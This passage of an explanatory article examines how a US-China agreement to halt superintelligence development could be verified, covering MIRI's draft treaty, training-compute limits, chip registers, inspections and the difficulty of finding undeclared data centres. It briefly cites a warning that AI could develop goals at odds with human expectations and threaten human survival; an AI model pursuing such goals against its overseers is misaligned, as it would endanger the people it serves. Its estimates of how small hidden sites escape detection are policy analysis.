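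| Neutral data centre | No date; still needs a plan | Proposals |
| Rules on all data-centre computing | Up to five years of serious effort | Parts of the system |

The confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 generation was not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, which a state could carry out on chips in its own building. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such technology in a trial of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. All three wanted the trial to succeed, so it is weak evidence of how well the technology would work between rivals.

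Parts of the gateway predate the 2026 specification. In 2020 researchers used repurposed network switches to build a device that rewrites the free fields in internet traffic. The specification combines this technique with hashing and optical splitters. A working demonstration would be a big step, but the neutral data centre would still have to be built and the buildings monitored.

Re-execution has advanced the most since 2025, perhaps because it needs only software and because ordinary customers also want to know whether they are getting the model they pay for. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to build a data centre that the United States and China both trust.

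The estimates also assume a serious effort, but known spending is small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure monitoring hardware and an expected $2–10 million more in 2025. The 2024 grants would buy about 100 H100s at $40,000 each. By November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI safety but had not announced any joint work on verification equipment, so the five years have probably not begun.

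## A draft treaty with an inspectorate, and the problem of undeclared sites

Monitoring devices and re-execution work only in data centres that inspectors know about. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban large training runs, gather every sizeable group of AI chips in declared sites and station inspectors there. A government could still break the ban at an undeclared site. In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small such a site must be for searchers to be likely to miss it.

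### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict how much computing would produce such a system, so the draft limits the number of operations in a training run instead.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
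| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the proposed maximum. Scher's team estimates that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so the draft lets people keep using them and restricts only further training. The team set the maximum below the level it considers dangerous, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

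### How chips would come under inspection

The draft treaty covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in separate buildings count as one group if they share a fast connection or work on the same job. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to register these chips, with serial numbers where available, and place them in declared facilities. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned. A university with 64 H100s might have to move them into such a centre, and its researchers would then use them over the internet.

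After that, the government would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and get approval for it, and inspectors could watch it. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that the government couldn't write off working chips as broken.

The draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at declared sites. Before a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations, the developer would show its code and data to the inspectorate. One inspector representing the United States and one representing China would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only training techniques from an approved list, and they could not remove data or storage devices.

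An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body would do the daily work, but either government could veto its decisions, and it would have to share everything it learned with both. The American and Chinese inspectors would both be outsiders at a data centre in Brazil, but at one in Texas, one would represent the host country and the other its main rival. Between the two powers, the system therefore resembles the mutual inspections of the missile treaties more than IAEA inspections. That may be the only arrangement either would trust. But an American company would have to show its training code to a Chinese inspector, and the draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information.

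The draft allows inspections of military and intelligence sites to rely less on physical access by foreigners and more on automated monitoring. It still requires proof that no forbidden work happens at these sites, where a government that wanted to cheat would probably start, but it leaves the method of proof to later negotiation.

### From verification to prevention

The register, the cameras and the re-execution of declared jobs all produce evidence of what chips are doing. The draft also requires inspectors to sign before a run can start, which goes beyond verification because an inspector can prevent the run by refusing.

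It also requires the operator to switch off chips if the technical body decides that current methods cannot show whether they are doing forbidden work. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off. This is much easier than verifying how chips are used, because an inspector with a power meter can see that a site has stopped working without interpreting code.

The power-off rule also makes the operator bear the consequences of uncertainty. In the chip-hour example from the nuclear comparison, an honest data centre could have 12% to 30% of its computing time unexplained. An IAEA-style inspectorate would report the gap and ask questions, whereas the MIRI draft could keep the whole site powered off until somebody found a better test. Operators would therefore have a strong reason to make their work easy to check. But verification methods are still immature, and the draft cites an estimate of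 two to five years to develop good monitoring features for chips. In the early years, the rule might shut down a lot of permitted computing.

Other articles are preventive from the start. They allow caps on chip speed and annual chip production, and they ban research that would make training general-purpose models much more efficient. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", including hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, it should first try sanctions and similar measures.

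### Searching for a site nobody declared

As Iraq's undeclared enrichment programme showed, inspectors cannot rely on a register alone, so somebody has to search for chips outside it.

Koopmanschap and Barten assessed the search by asking what data centres of different sizes look like from outside and which ordinary buildings they resemble. They drew on manufacturers' specifications, US building statistics and earlier research, but did not run a search themselves.

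| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling equipment | Similar ordinary buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

A large undeclared site is easier to detect than a small one because its cooling equipment is less common. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but need a cooling tower, which only 3% of US commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container cooled by a type of air conditioner found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

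For the satellite result, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish how often the program misses small data centres. If it found half of them on average, it would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

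Electricity records narrow the search a little. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most offices. But so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in their own country. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. Searchers also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a government hiding a site could generate the power itself.

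All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors might reveal an underground data centre, but they have to be placed nearby, so they can only confirm an existing suspicion. Employees may also reveal a hidden site, but this is less likely at a small site because it has few of them.

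Tracing chips to their owners accounts for many more chips than finding the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI did not trace, but guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each, or 1,000 sites of 1,000 each.

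### The gap between the limit and the search

An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10^14, so N of these chips reach a limit of L operations after

time in seconds = L ÷ (N × 4 × 10^14)

The last two columns of the table apply the formula to higher limits from other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

| H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
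|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | about 790 years |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 50 years | about 5,000 years |

A site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's limit in a month. Its chips would cost about $31 million at the draft's prices, and the site could look like a hospital from above. Searchers would have 29 days to find it before the developer could copy the finished model and take it elsewhere. If the site had 100 chips, they would have most of a year, but there would be almost no signs of it to detect.

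The MIRI team calculates shorter times because it assumes 8-bit operations and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, and 1,000 would take about 12 days.

A limit of 10^27, which two of the other proposals suggest, would nearly close the gap. A developer would need about 80,000 H100s to exceed that limit within a year, and a site of that size is hard to hide. But a limit that high may permit a dangerous model. A lower limit leaves a wider safety margin but requires inspectors to find buildings they probably cannot find.

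The gap matters less if danger begins far above 10^24 operations. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need eight years for a run of 10^26. But better algorithms would help a cheater by reducing the computing needed for a given capability. The draft cites an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the draft leaves unmonitored, could perform 10^22 operations in 18 days. This is why the draft also bans research into more efficient training.

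The table also shows how little time there would be to respond if a government openly broke the treaty. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. A government that did the same at a declared site with 100,000 H100s could switch the chips on and reach 10^24 operations that day, well before the end of the five days the draft gives an accused member to explain itself.

### Following chips from the factory

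Inspectors who search buildings have to pick out a few data centres among tens of thousands of similar sites. Their task is simpler with a register that tracks chips from the factory, because they only have to notice when chips fail to arrive.

Under the draft, tracking would begin with the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory and continue through packaging, testing, assembly into servers, sale and transport until the chips are running in a declared data centre. Suppose a packaging plant reports 5,000 chips sent to a server maker, which reports 5,000 sold to a data centre, but inspectors there count 4,000. The inspectors then know which 1,000 are missing and who had them last. They can report the discrepancy without knowing where the chips are, and suppliers can withhold further deliveries until someone explains it.

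Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory infeasible today because it would be so large and complex. They argue that if chip tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterwards. The hidden stock would then shrink as chips failed and became obsolete.

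Tracking does not cover chips sold before it starts. Scher's team points out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so these older chips would still matter even if new ones soon far outnumbered them. A thousand hidden H100s can complete the same training run whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million. The register would therefore be more useful if it began early, even before governments agreed on any limit for training.

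The draft suggests inspecting TSMC's factories in Taiwan under an arrangement like the one that covers the island's nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect those sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. China's chip industry could be harder to include. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to build up a domestic supply, according to The Straits Times. American inspectors would need access to China's chip factories too, and the draft would halt production at any plant they could not track.

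### Would the treaty be worth its costs?

Scher's team argues for the treaty on the grounds that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A country that stopped alone would mostly give its rivals time to catch up. The draft estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Neither government would believe the other's promise to stop, so a joint halt needs inspectors. Waiting would make their work harder, because more chips would be in circulation and a dangerous model would need fewer of them.

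Someone who puts the risk far below 10% will think the treaty sacrifices too much, because it would give up improvements in general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts specific applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but nobody can say how much the lost improvements would have been worth.

Other countries would have to admit inspectors but would get no vote on the limits unless the two founding members invited them onto the council. Governments would also gain power over their own citizens, since the draft has them track, interview and if necessary punish AI researchers. Scher's team replies that without a treaty, superintelligence might give unrivalled power to one to ten people. That reply holds only if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it. If it is a century away, people would live under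 the surveillance and get little protection in return.

The research ban would be hard to verify. According to the draft, leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them, but a small team working on a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers. The draft also concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models seemed unlikely to do much to advance superintelligence. Negotiators would have to reassess this for newer models. If models can do much of the research themselves, inspectors would also have to control how people use them, which the draft says would require more invasive measures.

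Enforcement looks weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so either country could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence service. If American spies found a hidden Chinese data centre, the United States could impose sanctions, withdraw from the treaty or attack China, which has nuclear weapons. The draft's threat of force is more believable against smaller countries, so the treaty might do more to help the United States and China restrain everyone else than to help them restrain each other.

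The threat of force could also make declarations less honest. Gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable, which the draft presents as an advantage, but a government that feared an attack, as Iran does, might keep some chips off the register.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Scher's team acknowledged in 2025 that there was no political will for such a treaty. The two governments have since begun to talk about AI safety, but nothing they have announced involves inspectors.

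On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the US and China had not said publicly who would staff the channel for AI incident alerts they had agreed on in September, or what would happen after an alert. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could help each side's experts get to know the other's, but they would not reveal how many chips either country has.

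Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump later told NBC that they both considered guardrails a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece reported. On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" and said that superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application.

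Bessent reported that the leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions this. An inspector would therefore have no text to check compliance against. VOA also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and he would presumably count an international inspectorate as such regulation.

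Chinese officials may be taking the danger more seriously than before. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the article did not call for slowing down. Some readers may also take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

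The US-Chinese dispute over chips is a more immediate obstacle. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from each other as long as the inspectorate tracked them. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only older chips, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened to retaliate against the latest US restrictions. Washington would have to relax its export controls or negotiate an exception to the draft's rule.

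As a more modest start, each government could give the other a list of its largest data centres. Scher's team thinks intelligence agencies probably already know where most of these are, so the lists would reveal little and each side could check the other's for omissions. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.
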